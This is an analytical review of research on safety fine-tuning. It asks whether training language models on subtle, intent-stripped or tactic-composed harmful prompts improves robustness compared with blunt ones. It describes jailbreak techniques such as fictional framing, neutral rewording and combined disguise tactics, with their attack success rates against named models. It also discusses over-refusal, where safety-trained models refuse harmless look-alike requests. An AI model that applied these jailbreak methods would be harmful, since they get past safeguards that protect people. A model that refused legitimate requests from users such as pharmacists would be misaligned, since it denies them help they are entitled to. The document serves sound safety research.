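# Does safety training on subtle synthetic risk scenarios make language models more robust than training on obvious ones?

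## Obvious and subtle training scenarios, and how a gain in robustness is measured

Safety fine-tuning teaches a language model to decline harmful requests and avoid harmful actions. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict ordinary text, and uses prompts paired with responses that the developers consider safe. Other language models now write many of these examples, since machine-written (synthetic) text costs far less than text from paid writers.

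Many synthetic examples are *caricatured data*, in which the wording or the plot states the harm openly, as when a request names the crime. In *subtle data*, the model has to infer the harm from context, purpose or consequences. To get subtle examples, developers can rewrite a blunt request to remove the alarming words while, ideally, keeping the same aim, which gives an *intent-stripped prompt*. They can also use *tactic composition*, which combines several known tactics of persuasion or disguise into a new attack prompt, or run an *adversarial search*, an automated process that generates prompts and keeps those on which a target model fails. These methods take more work than asking a model for a large number of openly harmful requests. The extra work is worthwhile only if the trained model becomes more robust, meaning less likely to fail on attacks that it has not seen.

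The training itself takes one of two forms. Under imitation, the model learns to reproduce a given safe response; under reward, it writes its own responses and an automatic check scores them. Developers usually mix harmful prompts with harmless ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as a weighted sum:

L = α · (loss on harmful prompts with refusals) + (1 − α) · (loss on harmless prompts with helpful answers)

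The loss measures how far the model's behaviour is from the desired behaviour, and α is a number between 0 and 1. A high α tends to make the model harder to attack but less reliable on ordinary work.

The same methods apply to agents, language models that act through tools such as a file system or a mailbox. An agent's *trajectory* is the record of its instructions, tool calls and tool results. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *DRAFT* that evidence of risk is sparse in trajectories, because a few decisive steps are scattered among many routine ones. Some developers train the agent itself, while others train a *guard model*, a separate model that labels prompts or agent actions as safe or unsafe. *Honeypot scenarios* are simulated situations that offer an AI an unethical way to reach its goal.

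### One deletion, two scenarios

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers. In an obvious training scenario, a manager tells it to delete the March audit logs so nobody finds the theft. In a subtle one, the agent gets a routine ticket asking it to delete all mail archives older than two years because a storage volume is nearly full. While listing the directory, it finds a short note in which the legal department states that two of the mailboxes are under legal hold, meaning their records must be preserved for a lawsuit. Carrying out the request would destroy evidence, even though nobody has mentioned a crime and the person who wrote the ticket may not know about the hold.

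Small changes would turn the subtle version into a legitimate job. The deletion would be acceptable if the hold had expired last month, or if the company had already copied the two mailboxes elsewhere. If the note were in a folder that the agent had no reason to open, the deletion would still do damage, but the agent would hardly be to blame. No similarly small change would legitimize or excuse following the order to hide a theft. Subtle scenarios are therefore closer to the line between harmful and harmless, which makes their labels less certain.

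Annotation exercises give some idea of how much less certain the labels on subtle scenarios are. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators judged prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same verdict on 128 of 160 automatically generated agent trajectories. Two annotators for *LPS-Bench* (2026) agreed on 210 of 216 cases, but they both came from the field of agent safety and had a written safety criterion for each case. So a good part of the uncertainty comes from missing rules, and an author can remove it by writing the rule down. The label then depends on the author's choice of rule, and another author might choose differently. The annotators of ASSEBench, a collection of agent trajectories, supplied both a strict and a lenient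 label for each item in its safety subset. According to *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), about 10% of the items are ambiguous.

Benchmark makers often discard the least clear cases. For *AURA-Eval* (2026), human annotators labelled agent thoughts and actions. They agreed unanimously on 165 items, reached a majority on 67 and tied on 11. The makers also dropped scenarios that had no clear user request. This is sensible, but it leaves the test with fewer of the cases in which a model trained on subtle data could go wrong.

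### The shortcut hypothesis and its rivals

The case for subtle data rests on a suspicion that models trained on obvious examples can learn to refuse trigger cues without judging the request. A *trigger cue* is a word or phrase with an openly negative meaning. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) divide these cues into inherent ones, such as "steal", and contextual ones, such as "without getting caught", which uses only neutral words and signals wrongdoing only inside a harmful request. They found trigger cues throughout two popular public collections of harmful prompts, along with many near-duplicate items.

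In the server example, "so nobody finds the theft" is a trigger cue. A model can handle this obvious example correctly by refusing any request that contains the word "theft", so nothing in the training pushes it to consider what the deletion would do. Researchers call such a rule a shortcut because it works on the training set for the wrong reason. The subtle ticket contains no such word, so the model can lower its loss only by connecting the note about the legal hold with the consequences of deleting the mail. If this account is right, training on subtle data should make unfamiliar attacks, including intent-stripped prompts, less successful. It should also reduce unnecessary refusals of harmless requests that contain an alarming word.

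Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, express the idea as φ(x) = φ_sem(x) + φ_surf(x), where the two terms are the signals from a prompt's meaning and from its surface wording. They offer the formula as a way of thinking and do not claim that a network stores the two signals separately. In their experiment, they kept the harmful requests the same and varied only the responses. They fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 general instructions and 256 safety examples. In one condition, each refusal began with a stock apology followed by an explanation; in another, it contained only the explanation. One of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 39% of the prompts in XSTest-Safe, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, when trained with the apologies and 71% when trained without them. Removing the apologies left its compliance with harmful prompts at 2% on AdvBench but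 raised it from 2% to 6% on a second set.

These results support the view that models rely on surface wording, and also complicate the comparison between caricatured and subtle data. The prompts were the same in both conditions, so the response format alone changed how much the model relied on this shortcut. A new dataset often changes both the prompts and the responses. If its responses are also more thoughtful, a gain may come mostly from them rather than from the subtlety of the prompts.

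Even if obvious scenarios teach models shortcuts, subtle ones may teach different shortcuts. Machine-written scenarios share patterns, such as a certain length or tone, or a plot in which the agent always discovers the danger in a note it finds by chance. A model could learn to refuse whenever it sees a memo from the legal department without understanding legal holds any better. Shortcuts need not involve alarming words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), attaching an unrelated sentence template to 1,000 harmful requests cut the refusal rate of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, from 40% to 2.5% in the most effective condition. *Safety Mirage* (2025) describes safety-tuned models for images and text whose refusals depended on the opening word of the question. If subtle data replace one shortcut with another, scores should improve on prompts from the same source as the training set but barely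 change on other prompts.

Another worry is that training on subtle data makes a model refuse harmless requests. Xue and colleagues found this problem even with fairly overt harmful prompts. They had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part of each harmful request in a training set. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. Before fine-tuning, a version of Llama 3 without built-in refusals declined 3.63% of these cleaned requests. After fine-tuning on refusals alone (α = 1), it declined all of them and 96.39% of loose paraphrases. With most of the weight on harmless examples (α = 0.2), it still declined 71.37% of the cleaned requests. The model had learned to associate refusal with the harmless parts of the prompts as well. Subtle prompts consist almost entirely of harmless parts, so one would expect the problem to be worse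 with them, but this experiment did not test that.

The usual countermeasure is the *contrastive benign prompt*, a harmless prompt written to look like a harmful one and paired with a helpful answer in training. For the server agent, it might be the same clean-up ticket with an expired hold. If general suspicion explains a gain, attacks should fail more often on every kind of test, and the model should also refuse more legitimate work. Because several of these effects can occur together in one model, a single score is weak evidence of which ones produced a gain.

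### Attack success rate and over-refusal

*Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of harmful prompts or scenarios in which the system does the harmful thing; lower is better. Take n harmful prompts q, up to K attempts at each, and a judge J that returns 1 when a response y counts as a success for the attacker. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, then give a common definition, in the present notation:

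ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one attempt t ≤ K]

*Over-refusal* means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. For m harmless look-alike prompts b and a judge R that returns 1 for a refusal, the rate is:

Over-refusal = (1/m) · Σⱼ R(bⱼ, yⱼ)

The two belong together, since a model that refuses every request has an ASR of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

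Both numbers depend heavily on how responses are judged. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models and scored the results in three ways. Translating requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic succeeded in 96.0% of cases when success meant the absence of stock refusal phrases, but in 2.7% when a language model judged whether the response gave a specific and convincing answer. Much of the gap arose because models translated the request back into English instead of answering it, as in 31 of the 50 responses that Nguyen and colleagues reviewed from one model. Keyword matching could also misjudge the models that Kim and Kim trained on explanations alone, which decline without a stock apology. Xue and colleagues used keywords to measure both attack success and refusals, so their exact percentages deserve some caution.

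The chance of at least one success also depends on the number of attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)^K over K attempts. When p is 1%, it rises to about 60% over 90 attempts, even though the model is no less robust.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on what counts as success, the range of harmful goals, and the attacker's resources. Two ASRs are comparable when both accurately estimate comparable quantities. They give the analogy of a drug trial that compares two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a comparison that no sample size could make valid. A developer who compares a 5% ASR on its own prompts with another team's 20% on different prompts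 has the same problem.

### Four degrees of separation between training and test

The range of goals and disguises in the test is the key choice when measuring whether subtle training data improves robustness. There are four levels of difference between a test and its training set.

| What is new in the test | What training and test may still share |
|---|---|
| Only the items; the same pipeline wrote them | Seed prompts, writing model, taxonomy, filter, judge |
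| A tactic that training left out | Often all five; the disguise alone differs |
| The generator, with other authors and models | Public seed prompts, similar harm categories, a related judge |
| The writers, who are real users | The judge, and real attacks if the training pipeline mined user logs |

Seed prompts are the starting examples that a pipeline expands, the taxonomy is its list of harm categories, and the filter discards unwanted candidates. A *same-generator test* is generated by the pipeline that made the training set, even if the two share no items or the test uses a held-out tactic. An *independent test* has different authors, models, seeds and taxonomy from the training set. An *in-the-wild attack* is one that real users wrote without a research pipeline.

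Models tend to score too high on synthetic tests when the same generator produced their training data. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) attributes this, in experiments on tabular data, to the trained model copying the generator's mistakes, which go unnoticed because the test set contains them too. Similarly, every image detector in *GenSyn10* (2026) exceeded 97% accuracy at telling real pictures from synthetic ones when the generator was the same in training and testing, but this did not guarantee good results on pictures from a generator held out of training.

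Test items can also leak into training data indirectly. Golchin and Wetter note that 25 of the 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT come directly from AdvBench, so a pipeline that uses AdvBench as seed material also uses part of StrongREJECT. The model that writes the training data can also reproduce test items without being asked to. *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) documents programming tasks in a synthetic training set that were equivalent in meaning to tasks in a public benchmark.

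A single model often writes the safe responses and grades the outcome, which may bias the measured gain in robustness. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained copies of a small model on responses from different large models and then had those large models judge the copies. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 were the judges, each favoured the copy trained on its own responses. With Mistral-7B as the small model, a judge's win rate for that copy was on average 23.6% above the mean of the two judges' rates. The effect was practically zero between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The study measured general answer quality, so the size of the bias in safety judgments is unknown.

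### How large a difference has to be

Test sets in this field often have a few hundred prompts or fewer, and scores vary by chance. For yes-or-no outcomes, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error, the typical size of this variation, as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of prompts. For an ASR of 12% on 200 prompts, the standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88/200) ≈ 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about 7.5% to 16.5%.

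If a second model scores 8% on a separate set of 200 prompts, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, here about 3.0 points. The 95% interval for the four-point improvement from 12% then runs from about −2 to +10, which includes zero. A drop from 12% to 5% would give an interval that excludes zero. Running both models on the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt usually narrows the interval, because both models tend to have difficulty with the same prompts.

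The standard error is larger when test questions are related. Miller found that it could be up to three times larger after accounting for questions that share a source text. Safety tests often disguise the same request in several ways. If 200 prompts came from 50 requests in four versions each, and the versions always succeeded or failed together, the test would have only 50 independent observations and the standard error would double to 4.6 points.

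The simple formula is also unreliable for small test sets and for rates near zero, which are often what safety tests find. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that with 100 items its nominal 95% intervals contain the true value only 92.5% of the time, and that the interval has zero width when there are no successes. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older correction for proportions. If none of 50 attacks succeeds, the Wilson interval for the true success rate extends up to about 7%. None of these intervals accounts for variation between training runs. Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data, with a different random seed, can produce two different scores.

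## Prompts with the intent left implicit, as a test and as training data

If safety-trained models rely on trigger cues, they should refuse a blunt harmful request but answer the same request once the cues are gone. Golchin and Wetter tested this prediction on ten finished models, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. Their prompts came from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests that researchers use to score models and seed newer datasets. The models answered most of the requests once the cues were removed, so implicit prompts look promising as training data. Only a training experiment can confirm that, and the few that exist have mixed results.

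### Cues and near-duplicates in two popular test sets

Many of the 520 prompts in AdvBench repeat one another. Golchin and Wetter turned each prompt into a vector that represents its meaning and computed the similarity of every pair, with 1 as the maximum. More than 45% of the prompts were near-copies of another prompt at a threshold of 0.95, and more than 11% were at 0.99. At a threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench prompts were unique, compared with nearly 94% of problems in a same-sized sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench is far less repetitive. At 0.85, 16% of its prompts had a near-copy, compared with 3.5% in a GSM8K sample of its size.

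When a test contains near-identical prompts, nearly the same refusal is counted several times. Such repetition also weakens a training set. Two hundred prompts drawn at random from AdvBench contain fewer than 200 different requests, which matters for a fine-tuning comparison described below. For their test, Golchin and Wetter kept one prompt from each group of near-copies, which left 207 prompts from AdvBench and all 200 from HarmBench.

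They then had GPT-5.1 rewrite every prompt in two ways at once. It replaced words that have negative or sensitive connotations with neutral ones, and it moved the request out of the real world into an invented setting such as a game. The instructions required it to keep the purpose and the relevant details. The mean ASR over the ten models rose steeply:

| Test set | Prompts | Mean ASR, original wording | Mean ASR, rewritten |
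|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

Golchin and Wetter developed the rewriting on the other two sets and used StrongREJECT as a check. Even the models that looked safest before the rewriting complied with most of the rewritten prompts. GPT-4o, for example, complied with none of the original AdvBench prompts but with 81.18% of the rewritten ones. The lowest compliance rate for any model on any rewritten set was 70.5%, for both Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GLM 5.1 on HarmBench.

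### How harmful the rewritten requests remain

Moving a request into fiction can change what it asks for. An answer about breaking into a vault in a game might describe methods that work on a real vault, or it might only describe the game's rules, in which case the model has done nothing wrong. Golchin and Wetter therefore had GPT-5.1 rate each response against a description of the original harmful aim, once for harm and once for practicality, meaning how readily a person could apply the content in the real world. Each scale had five grades, and they counted an attack as successful only if the response received one of the top three grades on both.

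The practicality rating excluded almost nothing. Of the responses rated unsafe, 99.26% on AdvBench and 98.08% on HarmBench also counted as practical, so the extra requirement lowered the mean ASR by only 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points. The threshold was lenient, since even content that needs "noticeable interpretation or restructuring" and is "not immediately operational" counted as practical. The judge's instructions also required it to consider every way someone could adapt the content. Golchin and Wetter do not break their successes down by grade, so it is unclear how many responses would have directly helped a criminal and how many contained only a general idea.

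Three human experts rated a sample of 100 responses. The judge matched their majority verdict in 90% of cases on safety and 94% on practicality, while pairs of experts agreed with each other in 82% of cases on safety and 77% on practicality. Simple agreement is a weak check when almost every item falls into one class, because a judge that called every response practical could also score highly. The disagreement among the experts may be more informative, since they differed on practicality in nearly a quarter of the comparisons.

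The before and after figures also come from slightly different measurements. For the original prompts, GPT-5.1 used separate instructions and gave no practicality rating. The same model wrote the rewritten prompts and judged the answers. These weaknesses are unlikely to account for a rise from 4% to 88%, but they make its exact size uncertain.

Golchin and Wetter's rewriting always combined neutral wording with a fictional setting, which is a bigger difficulty for the shortcut hypothesis. Fictional framing is itself a well-known form of *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model past its safety training, and people have also used it with requests that state the harm openly. The result therefore shows that these models fail on disguised requests, but not how much of the failure comes from the missing cues.

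### From finished models to the data that trained them

Golchin and Wetter extend their conclusion from test sets to training. They argue that alignment techniques "likely" depend too much on the cues found in public safety datasets. They point out that they derived their rewriting method from public datasets alone, yet it worked on every model they tried, open or closed, old or new. The models' developers had judged them reasonably safe in internal evaluations. If the internal data had been much subtler than the public data, at least some of the models would probably have held up better.

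The inference is reasonable, but Golchin and Wetter varied only the prompts given to finished models, not the training. A finished model has gone through pretraining and several rounds of fine-tuning on data that outsiders mostly cannot inspect. It may answer a rewritten request because its safety examples were full of trigger cues, because its developers wanted it to be helpful with fiction, or because it cannot tell when fictional details would work in reality. All three would produce the same failure, but each needs a different remedy. Even if the cues are the cause, the test doesn't show whether training on prompts without them would solve the problem or what drawbacks that would have.

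Kim and Kim come closer to a causal test. They chose five words common in both harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes: drug, kill, money, steal and shoot. They then built a training set for each word from the same 256 harmful requests. In each set, the responses to the about 51 requests containing the chosen word opened with a stock refusal sentence, while the other responses only explained why the request was a problem. They tested the trained models on 250 harmless prompts that sounded harmful, 50 for each word. Compliance fell on prompts containing the word singled out in training and stayed largely the same on the others.

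About 50 examples were enough to tie refusal to a single word. Because the experiment manipulated the responses and measured only harmless prompts, it shows that fine-tuning can create this shortcut, but not that the shortcut explains most refusals in commercial models. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026), a study of small open models, provides evidence that it does not. In a pre-registered test that varied harm and trigger words independently, refusal depended mainly on harm and secondarily on wording.

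### Producing implicit prompts at scale

*HARMTRANSFORM* (Zhu, 2025) describes a method for rewriting harmful requests so that their intent is implicit. Several copies of DeepSeek-V3, each assigned a different role, discuss how to disguise a request. Another copy summarises their points of agreement, and a final one writes the new version. Zhu recommends the rewritten prompts for safety training but did not train a model on them, so the paper doesn't show whether they make better training data than explicit ones.

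Zhu applied the method to 100 requests from an existing safety dataset. According to the judge, again DeepSeek-V3, 73 of the rewritten requests kept the harmful intent. Thirty-six both kept it and avoided a refusal, compared with 24 when a single model rewrote the request in one step. Avoiding a refusal is a weaker criterion than obtaining a harmful answer, so at most 36 would count as successful attacks by the usual standard. The debate's advantage was also unstable. In a separate sample of 50 requests, the debate changed the outcome in 14 cases, eight towards avoiding a refusal and six away from it.

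The 27 requests that lost their harmful intent matter more for training. If a developer paired all 100 requests with refusals, more than a quarter of the examples would teach the model to refuse harmless questions. Filtering can remove many of these if the filter can distinguish well-hidden intent from absent intent. When Zhu had a single model reflect on and revise its own rewrites, only 37 of the 100 requests kept their intent, so a pipeline that does more to hide the harm may also remove it more often.

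In *StealthGraph*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a larger pipeline and fine-tuned models on its output. They extracted concepts in medicine, finance, law and education from Wikidata, the structured database behind Wikipedia. A version of Llama-3.1-70B without safety training then wrote openly harmful requests about each concept in ten categories of harm. A classifier removed requests it classified as insufficiently harmful, and a fluency filter removed clumsy ones.

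A second stage rewrote these explicit prompts in indirect, technical language. A language model checked that each rewrite read naturally and kept the harmful intent. The pipeline then sent the rewrite to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If the answer served the original aim, the rewrite counted as successful and the pipeline stopped. Otherwise it tried again, up to ten times. Depending on the field, between 29% and 43% of the prompts ended with a successful rewrite. This produced three datasets: the explicit prompts, the implicit prompts (all the rewrites, successful or not), and the successful implicit prompts alone, which are the hardest.

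The prompts in the implicit set vary in subtlety. When no rewritten version passes the quality check, the algorithm returns the explicit original, and the final check tests only whether the intent was lost, not whether the prompt is still blunt. Some of the published implicit examples still name the harm, but in more formal words. One, about boarding school records, asks how the data could be used to violate the students' information security. "Implicit" in this dataset therefore often means that a prompt uses professional vocabulary, which is a narrower criterion than requiring the reader to infer the harm from context or consequences.

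Finished models nevertheless failed much more often on these prompts than on explicit ones. Across six models, the mean ASR was 15.17% on the explicit set, 61.58% on the implicit set and 84.92% on the hardest set. In a separate comparison with three newer models, the mean was 26.5% on the hardest set and 11.5% on WildJailbreak, a collection built by combining jailbreak tactics. The guard model Llama Guard 4 also let through 75.0% of the hardest prompts.

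Golchin and Wetter also tested Gemini 3 Pro, one of the newer models. The ASR against it was 31.0% on the hardest StealthGraph prompts, but between 78.5% and 86.1% on the three sets that GPT-5.1 had rewritten. Both methods remove alarming words, but only Golchin and Wetter's also puts the request in a fictional setting. The comparison is loose because the requests and judges also differed, but it suggests that a good part of the failure in their study came from the fictional setting or the generous grading, and that recent models cope better with neutral wording alone.

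### Fine-tuning on 200 refusals

For the training experiment, Zheng and colleagues first trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to follow general instructions. They then fine-tuned separate copies, each on 200 harmful prompts from a different source, paired with refusals. The prompts for two copies came from the public datasets AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer, and those for the other three came from the StealthGraph sets. Three language models judged the responses to each test, and an attack counted as successful if at least two judged that it had succeeded. The table gives the ASR in per cent, by training data (rows) and test prompts (columns).

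| Training data | HarmfulQA | CatQA | HEx-PHI | StealthGraph explicit | StealthGraph implicit | StealthGraph hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 63.0 | 65.5 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 90.0 |
| AdvBench | 11.0 | 7.0 | 16.0 | 11.0 | 36.0 | 55.5 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 12.5 | 12.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | 50.0 | 66.0 |
| StealthGraph explicit | 9.0 | 7.0 | 17.5 | – | 14.5 | 25.0 |
| StealthGraph implicit | 15.5 | 6.0 | 24.5 | 20.5 | – | 12.0 |
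| StealthGraph hardest | 12.0 | 7.0 | 27.0 | 18.0 | 6.0 | – |

HarmfulQA, CatQA and HEx-PHI are other researchers' public collections of openly harmful questions. Zheng and colleagues left out cases where the training and test sets would have been the same.

The main argument for implicit training data rests on the results in the last column. On the hardest prompts, the model trained on AdvBench failed 55.5% of the time, while the one trained on implicit prompts failed 12.0% of the time. Zheng and colleagues conclude that general-purpose datasets are ineffective against covert prompts from specialised fields, and that training on their own disguised prompts makes models more robust.

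The row for training on explicit StealthGraph prompts shows how much of that difference implicitness can explain. These prompts come from the same pipeline and the same four fields, but they state the harm openly. Training on them reduced the ASR on the hardest set to 25.0%. The gain therefore splits into two parts:

55.5 − 25.0 = 30.5 points from changing the source of the explicit prompts

25.0 − 12.0 = 13.0 points from making the prompts implicit

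Training on explicit prompts thus achieved about 70% of the improvement. The split is similar on the full implicit set, where the attack success rate was 36.0% after AdvBench training, 14.5% after explicit training and 6.0% after training on the hardest prompts. Explicit training was therefore enough for 21.5 of the 30 points of improvement.

Several features of the pipeline could produce the larger part. Its explicit prompts cover medicine, finance, law and education, as do the test prompts, while AdvBench is a general collection. The explicit prompts and the test prompts also share the same categories of harm, and the same model wrote both. The explicit prompts may also be more varied than 200 prompts from AdvBench, which is repetitive. A developer could get all these benefits by generating blunt requests on a wider range of specialised topics, which takes much less work than rewriting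 each one up to ten times.

The remaining 13-point difference is probably not due to chance. With 200 test prompts, its 95% interval is about 5.5 to 20.5 points. But this interval does not account for variation between training runs, because Zheng and colleagues fixed the random seed and report a single score for each combination.

### Shared sources and independent tests

The 200 hardest prompts used for testing come from the implicit set, specifically from the prompts whose disguise succeeded. *StealthGraph* does not state whether any of them were also among the 200 implicit prompts used for training. If Zheng and colleagues drew the training prompts at random, about 60 to 85 of them would come from the same successful group. The number of prompts that appear in both sets would then depend on the size of the full pool. The 12.0% ASR could partly reflect memorised prompts.

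The explicit training set may overlap with the test less directly, because every implicit prompt is a rewritten explicit one. A model could train on a blunt request and later be tested on the disguised version, which would make explicit training look more effective against disguised requests than it is. An experimenter could prevent both problems by keeping each original request and all its rewrites together, in either the training set or the test set. Even then, the training and test prompts would come from the same generator.

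The advantage disappears on the three public collections, which are the closest the study comes to independent tests. The average ASR over HarmfulQA, CatQA and HEx-PHI was 68.5% without safety training, 11.3% after training on AdvBench, 11.2% after training on explicit StealthGraph prompts and 15.3% after training on either implicit set. Training on implicit prompts did about as well as training on AdvBench on CatQA but clearly worse on HEx-PHI, where the ASR was 24.5% against 16.0%. Pooled over 600 prompts, the four-point deficit has a 95% interval from just above 0 to about 8 points, so it may be small, but these results give no evidence of a gain.

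The same weakness appears on StealthGraph's own explicit prompts, where the model trained on AdvBench had an ASR of 11.0%, while those trained on the implicit and hardest sets had 20.5% and 18.0%. The implicit training data was made by rewriting prompts like these, yet it was less useful against them than AdvBench's general collection of exaggerated requests. A model trained only on technical, indirect requests apparently learns less about refusing crude ones. Mixing explicit and implicit prompts would be an obvious remedy, but the published comparison has no mixed training set.

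The averages in Zheng and colleagues' table give a more favourable impression, at 22.75% for training on AdvBench and 14.00% for training on the hardest implicit set, but they cover different tests. The AdvBench average covers all six. The other average omits the hardest test prompts because the model had trained on them, and AdvBench training did worst on those prompts. Over the five tests that both models took, the averages are 16.2% and 14.0%.

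The prompts in all three public collections are openly harmful, so they can test whether training on implicit prompts weakens ordinary defences, but not whether it helps against disguised requests from other sources. Testing that would require implicit prompts written by another team with other models and seed material, which the study does not include. Its evidence that training on implicit prompts helps comes from a single pipeline's prompts, and that pipeline used the chat version of the same Llama model to judge which disguises worked.

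### Unmeasured refusals and a first estimate of the cost

Zheng and colleagues measured the side effects of safety training with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. The score was 49.75 before safety training and between 42.68 and 43.59 afterwards, depending on the dataset. They describe this as capability preservation at a level similar to existing datasets. The levels are similar, since the model trained on implicit prompts scored less than one point below the one trained on AdvBench. But all five safety-trained models lost about six to seven points, so none of the datasets fully preserved capability.

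MMLU consists of exam questions, so it does not measure over-refusal, and *StealthGraph* reports no refusal rate on harmless prompts in its main results or appendices. This is a serious gap because the safety stage used harmful prompts paired with refusals, and the paper's description mentions no harmless examples alongside them. This corresponds to α = 1 in the formula for a mixed training loss, the setting in which Xue and colleagues saw a model refuse every cleaned request.

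The work of Xue and colleagues also suggests which harmless prompts would be most likely to be wrongly refused. In the model's internal representations, the harmless questions it wrongly refused lay closer to the cleaned requests than the ones it answered did. Cleaning a blunt request leaves phrases such as "write a guide", but an implicit StealthGraph prompt would still contain terms from pharmacology, investment or school administration. A model that learns to refuse 200 prompts full of such terms might also refuse a pharmacist who asks about a dangerous interaction between two drugs.

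General suspicion of technical language could also explain the robustness gains. It would lower the ASR on every StealthGraph test but barely change it on HarmfulQA or HEx-PHI, which is roughly the pattern in the table. A better understanding of hidden intent within the four fields would produce the same pattern. Testing the models on a few hundred legitimate questions from doctors, accountants, lawyers and teachers would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

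One fine-tuning study on reworded prompts, *Friend or Foe* (Ding, Kuang and colleagues, 2025), did measure refusals. The researchers made small grammatical changes to harmful requests so that they read like questions of general interest. As a defence, they fine-tuned Qwen-2.5, an open model, on prompts annotated with the underlying intent. The attack success rate fell by 61 percentage points, to 25%, but the model's refusal rate on the harmless prompts in XSTest rose from 4% to 25%.

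The model thus became much harder to attack, but it also began to reject one in four harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Some of this over-refusal may be inherent in the task. When a harmful request reads like a question of general interest, a historian or a student could ask it in the same words, and nothing in the prompt distinguishes them from someone with worse intentions. A model that learns to refuse such questions will therefore refuse some honest users, however well it understands the text.

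## An ablation study with combined jailbreak tactics

Zheng and colleagues trained on implicit prompts without harmless examples, and they had no disguised test prompts from another source. *WildTeaming at Scale* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024), an older and much larger experiment, has both. Jiang and colleagues built a safety dataset with separate parts for direct harmful, direct harmless, disguised harmful and disguised harmless prompts. They then ran an ablation study, training models with some of the parts left out. This shows more clearly than *StealthGraph* which parts of the training data help against attacks from other sources.

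### From chat logs to four kinds of example

WildTeaming, the pipeline behind the dataset, begins by collecting tactics from real conversations. Jiang and colleagues took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in two public chatbot logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They sent these prompts to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept the roughly 16,850 that a safety classifier judged to have produced a harmful answer. The researchers read about 200 of these and identified 35 tactics, such as giving the model a role to play or placing the request in a story. GPT-4 then went through all the prompts, marking known tactics and describing new ones.

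This produced about 105,000 tactic descriptions, which the researchers grouped by similarity into 5,688 clusters. The number of clusters depends on the similarity threshold and the number of prompts. Many of the tactics are variations on themes such as role play and fictional characters. The number of tactics per prompt is easier to compare across sources. The mined prompts contained 6.3 tactics on average, while samples from three public safety training sets contained about two.

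Next, a language model rewrites a direct harmful request using a random selection of tactics. One filter discards off-topic rewrites, and another discards those that are no longer risky. The main advantage of combining tactics this way is variety. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming had an attack success rate of 79.9%, only slightly above the 78.6% of PAIR, an earlier automated method. But when Jiang and colleagues averaged the success rates for finding one, two, three, four and five clearly different attacks within 30 attempts, WildTeaming scored 60.1% and PAIR 44.9%.

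They used the pipeline to create WildJailbreak, a set of 262,000 prompts with responses:

| | Harmful prompts, paired with refusals | Harmless prompts, paired with helpful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 50,050 | 50,050 |
| Adversarial | 82,728 | 78,706 |

GPT-4 wrote the direct harmful requests in 13 risk categories. Most state their aim openly, so this part is close to caricatured data. The adversarial harmful prompts are rewrites of these requests with two to seven jailbreak tactics each. The direct harmless prompts sound alarming or touch on a sensitive subject but ask for something legitimate, such as how to avoid bacteria when preparing raw sushi. The pipeline also rewrote these to produce the adversarial harmless prompts, which look like jailbreaks but contain no harmful request.

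Only some of the adversarial harmful prompts are subtle. Some tactics hide the aim behind coded language or implication. Others surround an openly harmful request with a fictional character or irrelevant instructions, so a trigger cue can remain after the rewriting. The dataset therefore tests the value of disguised examples in general, and only partly the value of examples whose harm the model has to infer.

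This dataset allows a cleaner comparison of prompts than most new datasets. Each adversarial harmful prompt is paired with the refusal that GPT-3.5 wrote for the direct request behind it. The direct and adversarial parts therefore share harmful aims and responses, and differ mainly in prompt wording. A gain from the adversarial part is very unlikely to come from more thoughtful refusals, which were a possible explanation for gains elsewhere.

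### Seven training mixtures

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, on 300,000 general instructions. They had removed refusals from this set because some responses declined a harmful request and then fulfilled it anyway. The full run added 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, 50,000 from each of its four parts, and other runs left out one or more parts.

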